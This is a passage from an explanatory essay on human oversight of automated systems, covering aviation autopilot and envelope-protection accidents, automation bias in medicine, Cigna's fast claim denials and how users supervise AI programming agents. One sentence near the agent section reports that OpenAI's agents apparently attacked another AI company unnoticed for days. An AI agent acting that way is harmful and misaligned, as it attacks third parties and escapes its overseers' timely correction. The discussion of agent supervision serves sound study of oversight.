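Airbus uses hard limits. A crew can still get past them by switching off enough equipment to force the aircraft into alternate law, but they have to find the right buttons on a panel. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, to warn the pilot, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

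Airbus's defenders argue that a hard limit lets a pilot who suddenly has to avoid a mountain or another aircraft pull the stick all the way back at once. Without the limit, the pilot would probably pull more cautiously for fear of stalling or overloading the aircraft, because few airline pilots have ever flown at the design limit of 2.5 g, two and a half times the normal load.

Advocates of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should be able to choose a damaged aircraft over a crash. They cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine in 1985 and fell almost vertically near San Francisco. The crew recovered by pulling more than 5 g, about twice the design limit, which damaged the tail. A hard load limit would have prevented that pull. Airbus replied that its A320 would never have fallen, because its flight protections would have kept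 it level after the engine failed.

Neither side can test its claim on that flight. Airbus's argument depends on the computers having correct data, while the argument for soft limits depends on the pilot having judged the emergency correctly.

### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

An aircraft can resist its pilot even without a hard limit. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya when the first officer, who was flying, accidentally triggered the go-around lever. In a go-around, the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away under high thrust. The captain noticed the mistake and told him to correct it.

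According to Japanese investigators, the crew engaged the autopilots while the aircraft was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots commanded a climb. The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent, and the captain urged him to push harder. Pushing moved the elevators, but in this mode it did not disconnect the autopilots. They responded by moving the horizontal stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

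The crew did disconnect the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. An automatic function then added thrust because the angle of attack was high, and the added thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and attempted a go-around, but the nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed at the airport. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

To override the autopilot effectively, the crew had to press the disconnect button on the control wheel before the stabilizer had moved far. They knew of the button but apparently did not understand that pushing against the autopilot in this mode would put the aircraft further out of trim, although the flight manual warned of this. No alarm alerted them that the stabilizer was moving against the elevators.

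In 1993, after earlier incidents of the same kind, Airbus had offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet when a pilot pushed the column with more than about 15 kilograms of force. It made pushing the column, as the first officer had instinctively done, a working override. China Airlines had not yet installed the modification on this aircraft because Airbus had only recommended it and the airline did not consider it urgent. The French authorities made it mandatory after the crash. *SE032*, a set of recommendations on autoflight design, later called more generally for autopilots to yield to significant manual forces.

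### Qantas 72: a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. Three air data inertial reference units supplied its computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, which it marked as valid. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but the spikes that caused the first dive showed 50.6 degrees.

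The computers had a method for dealing with false readings, which the ATSB set out in detail:

- They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
- If either angle differed too much from the middle value of all three, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds instead.
- If the discrepancy lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
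- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they used the current average once, without limiting how far it could jump.

A spike shorter than a second was too brief for the computers to reject the unit. If another spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers included it in the average. Here they averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of 2.3 degrees. The result was about 26 degrees, which was far above the stall threshold but just low enough to keep the stall protection active. An average above 30 degrees would have put the aircraft into alternate law and removed that protection.

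The stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6, for a total of 10 out of the 15 degrees available. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds it did not affect the aircraft's pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the movement threw people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less severely, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

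The crew had an override that would have prevented both dives, a button on the overhead panel that switched off the air data part of unit 1. They had two minutes to press it before the first dive, but no procedure called for it. The fault light and message concerned the unit's other part, which measures the aircraft's motion and attitude. None of the many caution messages mentioned a threat to the flight controls. The captain told AIN (2017), an aviation news service, that no warning indicated that the aircraft could manoeuvre violently on its own. The ATSB concluded that most crews could not reasonably have been expected to find the button in time.

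Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) reports that when the captain's first pull on the stick had no effect, he released it and then made small nose-up inputs. He credited his training as a US Navy pilot and doubted that most pilots would release the stick instinctively. Releasing it mattered because the controls came back suddenly, and the ATSB noted that an excessive sidestick response could have made the recovery more violent. Airbus told the magazine that it is committed to ensuring that control ultimately rests with the flight crew. On flight 72, control returned to the crew only after most of the harm had happened.

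Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off both parts of the faulty unit (ATSB, 2011). Qantas added it to simulator sessions and route checks. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same fault, and its crew switched off the air data part after 28 seconds. In 2006, a crew without the procedure had taken 30 minutes, and had acted only after noticing an intermittent fault light for the air data part. The December crew had the same button but now knew when to press it. These are single cases, however, and the December crew also had recent reason to be alert.

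After the December event, Airbus revised the procedure again, adding another switch so that other systems would not use the false data. It also redesigned the software to remove the 1.2-second period and to reject a unit whose angle-of-attack readings oscillate suspiciously. As with the redesigned MCAS, safety now depends less on how quickly a crew finds the override.

### Lufthansa 1829: switching off the data

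On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing from Bilbao towards Munich. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen in position. Because the two stuck sensors gave matching readings, the computers treated the working third sensor as faulty.

The stuck value was harmless at first. But an aircraft stalls at a smaller angle of attack as it approaches the speed of sound, so the software lowers its threshold as the Mach number rises. The threshold eventually fell below the stuck value, and the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet in roughly a minute before the crew stopped the descent by holding the sidestick well back. They then had to keep holding it back to fly level.

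The sidestick was only a partial and unreliable override here. The European Aviation Safety Agency later warned that in the worst case even full back stick might not stop the nose-down movement. The crew ended the problem by switching off air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law, where the false stall protection no longer acted. They had no checklist for the fault that included this remedy, and found it after consulting the airline's technicians on the ground.

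To regain ordinary control, they had to deliberately give up a safety function and some of their data. This is harder to think of than pressing a button marked "disconnect", especially because pilots normally want more working instruments in an emergency. In December 2014, the agency issued an emergency directive requiring crews who saw these symptoms to keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two. Later directives required airlines to replace certain sensors.

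Three-way redundancy failed on Qantas flight 72 because the software acted on false data from one source, and on Lufthansa flight 1829 because two sources failed in the same way. According to the ATSB, Airbus had considered whether two angle-of-attack values could be wrong together when it developed the A330 and A340, and judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". The A321 processes the data differently, but the Lufthansa incident shows that this judgement needs care, because cold or moisture can affect two sensors on the same aircraft at once, so their failures are not independent.

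### US Airways 1549: help and constraint in the same landing

When the sensors are right, a hard limit can both help and restrict a pilot. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, lost almost all thrust after hitting a flock of geese. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The NTSB found that the aircraft was slow enough in the last 150 feet of its descent to activate its high-angle-of-attack protection. The captain could therefore pull the sidestick fully back without risking a stall, which he had no engine power to recover from. He also had to deal with an emergency checklist and choose a landing site during a very short descent.

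The protection also weakened the captain's nose-up commands shortly before touchdown, because part of its software damps slow swings in speed and pitch. This kept the aircraft from reaching the highest angle of attack that normal law could theoretically provide at its weight and configuration. A little more pitch might have softened the impact, which broke open the underside of the rear fuselage. But without the protection, a pilot would have had to find that extra pitch by feel, close to the stall and seconds before hitting the water, and pulling slightly too far could have dropped the aircraft onto the river. The NTSB considered the protection useful on balance, and that seems right, although a single landing cannot show how an unprotected aircraft would have fared.

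The captain did not need to disable anything, and a switch for doing so would have helped little in the time he had.

### What US rules require

In the United States, 14 CFR 25.1329, *Flight guidance system*, sets requirements for autopilots and automatic thrust control on large aircraft. The government's online text (eCFR), as of 10 June 2026, distinguishes between disconnecting the autopilot and overpowering it.

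Each pilot must have a quick-release control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, within easy reach while flying. The controls for disconnecting automatic thrust must be on the thrust levers. Manufacturers must assess what would happen if either system failed to disconnect on command. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning that is distinct from every other warning in the cockpit.

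The rule also limits the transient, or unexpected disturbance in the aircraft's controls or flight path, that disconnecting may cause. Under normal conditions, it may be no more than minor, such as one that causes slight extra work for the crew or some physical discomfort for the people in the cabin. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be no more than significant, which can include non-fatal injuries, and recovering from it must not require "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength".

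Under paragraph (l), the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the controls. On flight 140, the autopilot stayed connected under such a force and drove the stabilizer the other way, which is the kind of hazard the paragraph rules out. The paragraph does not specify how to avoid the hazard, so a manufacturer could make the autopilot disconnect at a certain force or prevent it from trimming against the pilot. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) describes one acceptable way of showing compliance, but the rule itself sets no specific force at which the autopilot must disconnect.

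Paragraph (i) covers the confusion that comes before a struggle with the autopilot. The cockpit must show which mode is active, and the position of a selector switch does not count. But showing the mode is not always enough. On flight 140, the captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, yet the crew did not get it out of that mode in time.

The override provisions cover the autopilot and automatic thrust. They do not give pilots a general right to overpower envelope protection, which is part of the flight control system. When the nose dropped on Qantas 72, the autopilot was already off and the captain was flying by hand, so the quick-release button could not help him.

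### Mistaken overrides

An autopilot that disconnects when somebody pushes hard enough on the controls can be overridden by accident. This happened on Aeroflot flight 593, which crashed in Siberia on 23 March 1994, a month before the Nagoya crash. The captain had let his teenage son sit at the controls of the Airbus A310. The boy turned the control wheel against the autopilot for long enough to disconnect its control of the ailerons, which bank the aircraft. No alarm sounded, and the crew did not notice the change until the aircraft was banking steeply. All 75 people on board died.

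A higher force threshold would have made that accident less likely, but it also makes a deliberate override harder. A loud warning lets the crew correct an accidental disconnection without making a deliberate one more difficult.

A false stall warning and a real one can look alike from the cockpit. Flight 72 had repeated stall warnings while flying normally, and flight 447 had them in a real stall. The A330, like most airliners, did not display the angle of attack to its pilots, so they had to judge from other instruments. A switch that turned off the stall protection would have helped the Qantas captain, but a frightened or disoriented pilot could use it in a real emergency and stall the aircraft.

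Suppose, with invented numbers, that stall protection activates 1,000 times, correctly in 990 cases and falsely in 10, and that crews with an easy off switch use it in 80 per cent of the false cases and 2 per cent of the correct ones. They would switch off a protection that was endangering them 8 times and one they needed about 20 times. Even with good judgement, crews would make more harmful overrides than helpful ones because false activations are rare. It is realistic to assume they are rare, since the ATSB found only one case of this software flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours.

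The two mistakes may do different amounts of harm, so the counts alone do not settle the matter. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw on flight 72 could have led to a worse outcome, whereas an unrecovered stall usually kills everyone on board. The Lufthansa fault was more dangerous because it could have kept pushing the nose down. This is a reason to give crews a way to override the system that takes a deliberate action and is covered by a checklist. A crew is unlikely to switch off two air data units on the overhead panel by accident, but it is also unlikely to do so deliberately without having learned why it should.

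## Noticing the error in time and knowing what to do

The crews of Ethiopian flight 302 and Qantas flight 72 knew within seconds that something was wrong, because the aircraft's nose dropped. They had difficulty working out why and what to do about it. A doctor who accepts a machine's wrong reading of a scan may not notice the error, because a wrong output usually looks like a right one. Pilots and doctors need knowledge and attention to override a machine correctly, and working with a reliable machine can weaken both.

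### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in computer-controlled industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that the engineers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

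Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so operators see the trend only once it is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

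Bainbridge considered it a more serious problem that the operator has to check a machine that does the job better, which she called "an impossible task". A computer decides faster than a person, considers more factors and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and that judgement is a poor standard if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

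In an invented example, a machine and a reviewer each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 260 questions, and the machine is right on 180 of those. A reviewer who overrides the machine at every disagreement makes 180 wrong overrides and 80 correct ones, which lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. The reviewer improves the result only by recognising when the machine is likely to be wrong.

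People can sometimes catch the errors of a machine that usually decides better than they do, so "impossible" is too strong as a general rule. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that still appears in the records, and can then judge that case better than a machine that otherwise has more information. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it, as when a programmer runs a piece of code to see whether it works. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the person has the same information as the machine and no independent way to test the output.

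Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only watching, experienced operators may perform like inexperienced ones and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

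They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly must decide with very little information. The Lufthansa crew over Spain could hold the aircraft level and consult technicians on the ground, but the crew of flight 302 had no time for that.

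Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Organisations that plant errors as a test run the same risk.

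Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, mostly from process control. Later studies in medicine provide more direct evidence on whether professionals notice a machine's errors.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, a training set, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

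| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists typically gave the right category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists got five or six right, but still missed more than half of the errors. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

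All three groups also made false overrides, rejecting about one in five correct suggestions, and experience made almost no difference to that rate. The radiologists were therefore willing to reject suggestions, but the ones they rejected were often correct.

These figures compare mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, and do not show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. If the 12 images were harder than the rest, that would explain part of the gap. The experiment also made 30 per cent of the later suggestions wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. That should have made the errors easier to notice, since frequent errors give a radiologist more reason to be suspicious.

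AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71 per cent of these alone, but only 39 per cent with the AI. Practice cannot explain the fall, because having seen the cases before should, if anything, have helped the readers the second time.

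Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. When the AI missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on parts of the image slightly less often than when unaided (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These differences are small compared with the fall in detection, so they probably explain only part of it. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and been reassured because the AI hadn't marked it.

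The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 normal cases where it marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent without it. The low scores on some marks may have reassured them. A false alarm gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, so the reader has to search the whole image as if the AI were not there.

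The study had only ten readers, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. It therefore cannot establish how many cancers readers would miss in a clinic. It does show that a person working with an AI system does not find errors as well as the same person working alone. An organisation that combines error rates measured separately for the person and the AI will overestimate its safety.

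### Why explanations do not reliably help

A common remedy is to show people why the system produced its output, so that they can spot faulty reasoning. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients with major depression. The clinicians made some choices alone and others with a computer recommendation, which sometimes came with one of several forms of explanation. The researchers scored each choice against the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

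The clinicians were not significantly more accurate with recommendations than when they chose alone. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, their accuracy fell significantly below that baseline. The explanation did not reveal the error and may have made the recommendation more convincing.

An explanation usually lists the factors that contributed to a system's output, such as a patient's age or earlier treatments. These can all be true and relevant while the conclusion is wrong, because the system has weighed them badly or lacks an important fact. To find the error, the clinician still has to work through the case independently. A short, plausible explanation makes that seem unnecessary, and many reviewers do not have time to read a long one.

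Radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also followed most of the wrong suggestions, even though the software could display a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image with the results of the supposed analysis. Dratsch nevertheless proposed showing how confident the system is and teaching users how it reasons, according to RSNA. The EDPS likewise recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. A score can direct attention to doubtful cases, but it doesn't help users catch errors when the system is confident. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, the AI displayed scores only for areas it marked, so readers saw no score for a cancer it had missed.

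Explanations are more useful when they point to something the person can quickly check against another source. If a program recommends refusing a benefit because of an income of €3,000 a month, a caseworker can compare that figure with the payslip. The antidepressant experiment did not give clinicians an equally decisive check, and its standard of correctness was expert opinion. It is still good evidence that adding an explanation does not by itself make people better at catching errors, but because of these limits it is not evidence against every kind of explanation.

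### Whether people lose the skill

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is harder to test, because researchers have to observe people's unaided work before and after they start using a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

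In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

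The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

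The study was observational, however, and the introduction of AI was not the only change between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argued that heavier workloads could have tired the doctors or left them less time. He also doubted that specialists with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

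Detection rates with the AI switched on also give some reason for doubt. They averaged 25.3 per cent, higher than the 22.4 per cent without AI in the same period but lower than the 28.4 per cent before its introduction. If the tool had only weakened the doctors' unaided work, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as high as the earlier one. A lower rate in both groups suggests that something affected all the examinations, such as workload or a different mix of patients. This evidence is weak too, because the difference between the AI-assisted rate and the earlier rate was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may also have searched less carefully themselves even when the tool was on, which could explain the lower AI-assisted rate.

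Other results are also mixed. The detection rate fell at all four clinics, but most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Those data would have helped distinguish hurried examinations from a loss of ability.

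The study is therefore a warning that should be tested in a randomised trial, and the researchers call for crossover trials. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Doctors who have lost a skill need practice without the tool, those who have stopped concentrating may need a different way of working, and overloaded doctors need fewer patients. In all three cases, though, a hospital would be wrong to assume its staff can still work at their old standard when the AI fails.

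### Seconds per case

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer needs time. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, reviewed certain claims for payment. An algorithm called PxDx compared each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial on medical grounds.

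According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former doctor described clicking through 50 in 10 seconds. Records show that another doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases, which gave them a speed target and little time for each case.

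The 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours in total. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 15 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. The system's low cost therefore depended on fast reviews.

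One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. To catch the error at the start, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the code mismatch the algorithm had found. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

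Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, the company also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

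This last point is partly right. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a diagnosis, a doctor does not need to reread the research for every claim. But then the medical judgement was made when the policy was written, and the doctor's signature adds a safeguard only if the doctor looks for cases the policy does not fit. The reported average may also include some longer reviews among many bulk approvals. Even so, if it is anywhere near correct, most of these claims cannot have received a review that could find such an exception.

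No court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for the denied benefits but let part of the case proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. In the surviving claims, the patients allege that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law. By 24 August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would allow them to sue on behalf of others. The trial was then set for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna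 in Connecticut over PxDx.

### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent, an AI system that can take actions such as running code or sending messages, can approve each action beforehand or let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents data on how users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, choose between these approaches. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval.

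Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight. New users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who has to approve dozens of harmless actions may soon click without reading, as doctors do when they get too many alerts. Bainbridge's account of vigilance also suggests that few people could check every step attentively for hours. A user who approves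 fewer actions but understands the task and notices when the agent makes a mistake may well catch more errors.

The usage data are not enough to confirm this, because they cover interruptions and not the errors that users caught or missed. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting errors. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but only 32 per cent of interruptions were of this kind. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If the proportions are the same for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3 of every 100 turns.

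The increase may have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also be interrupting actions they would once have refused, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at that point instead of interrupting it later. Without a count of those refusals, more interruptions do not necessarily mean more overrides. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

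Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the action can still be undone. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long. Noticing can also take days. OpenAI found only on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked another AI company on 11–13 July.

Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic points out, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, which raises Bainbridge's problem again. The interpretation that fewer approvals and more interruptions mean better supervision is reasonable but unproven for programming, and much less convincing for work that nobody can test before it takes effect.

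Approval still makes sense for actions that nobody can take back, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of agent actions on its public API as apparently irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before those, its user would see few enough requests to read each one. But the agent would first have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the user would still have to find errors in the rest of the work by watching or testing it.

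## Rules, targets and blame that discourage overrides

A reviewer who has found an error still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the trouble. Even if an organisation allows overrides, it can discourage them by making it slower or riskier to disagree with the machine than to agree. Reviewers may then accept an output they think is probably wrong.

An organisation can discourage overrides by requiring a written reason for disagreeing with the machine but none for agreeing. The reason takes time to write and leaves a document that someone can later use against the reviewer. A rule that a supervisor must approve each override adds more work, and the supervisor may refuse. Targets can also discourage overrides, even when they don't mention them. The extra time an override takes makes it harder to meet a throughput target, such as a number of cases per day, while an agreement target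 counts every override against the reviewer, including the correct ones. An organisation may also blame the individual when an override turns out badly but nobody when a wrong output goes through.

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with what welfare recipients had declared and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

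### When an override is worth it to the reviewer

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Both the model and its figures are illustrative. Let p be the reviewer's belief, from 0 to 1, that the system is wrong. The other quantities are gains and losses to the reviewer, all in the same unit:

- g is the credit for a correct override.
- s is the blame for following a wrong output.
- b is the blame for a false override.
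- c is the effort of overriding.

A reviewer who overrides can expect p × g − (1 − p) × b − c. One who follows the system can expect −p × s, since following a correct output brings neither credit nor blame. Overriding pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

p > (b + c) / (g + s + b)

Suppose g, s and c are each 1, and b is 8. The threshold is then 9/10, so the reviewer has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the system is wrong before overriding is worthwhile. If the organisation blames people as much for following a wrong output as for a mistaken override, so that s is also 8, the threshold falls to 9/17, or about 53 per cent.

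| Situation | g | s | b | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy blame for false overrides only | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Equal blame for both mistakes | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Heavy blame for false overrides, high credit for correct ones | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Light blame for both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Heavy blame for false overrides, no extra effort | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 |
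| Heavy blame for false overrides, double effort | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |

Credit for a correct override lowers the threshold just as blame for following a wrong output does, so an employer can lower it by rewarding good catches instead of frightening people about missed errors. Blame for false overrides, b, cannot deter a reviewer who is certain that the system is wrong, however large it becomes, but effort can. Such a reviewer gains by overriding only if the effort, c, is smaller than g + s, the sum of the credit and the blame for following. If both are small, having to fill in a long form is enough to remove that gain. An agreement target works like extra effort, because an override counts against the reviewer whether or not it was correct.

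Requiring a supervisor's approval discourages overrides further. If the supervisor approves only a share q of requests, the reviewer puts effort into every request but gets an override for only that share, so c in the formula becomes c/q. If both mistakes bring equal blame and the supervisor approves one request in five, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 13/17, or 0.76.

None of these thresholds accounts for harm to the person whose case is being decided. Suppose leaving a wrong output in place does four times as much harm as overriding a correct one. Ignoring effort, overriding then reduces expected harm whenever p is above 0.2. A reviewer with a personal threshold of 0.90 would let outputs stand when p is between 0.2 and 0.90, even though overriding them would reduce expected harm.

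People do not calculate like this, and many will override even when it disadvantages them, because they care about the applicant or patient. That concern can be included in g, but nobody can measure it precisely. The model also treats p as fixed, although a reviewer who expects no benefit from finding errors will probably stop looking for them. The model is useful mainly for working out which pressure an organisation would have to change.

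### Poland: a tool that staff disliked and rarely overrode

The algorithm in Poland's job centres relied partly on a computer-based interview, whose questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, HIIG reports that a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The algorithm put 2 per cent of unemployed people in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. People in profile III had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

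A wrong profile could therefore deprive someone of help they needed, yet advisers changed the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Their offices' approval of the tool does not seem to explain this low rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should be changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. These responses do not strictly contradict the low rate of changes, since a job centre can dislike a system without thinking that most of its results are wrong.

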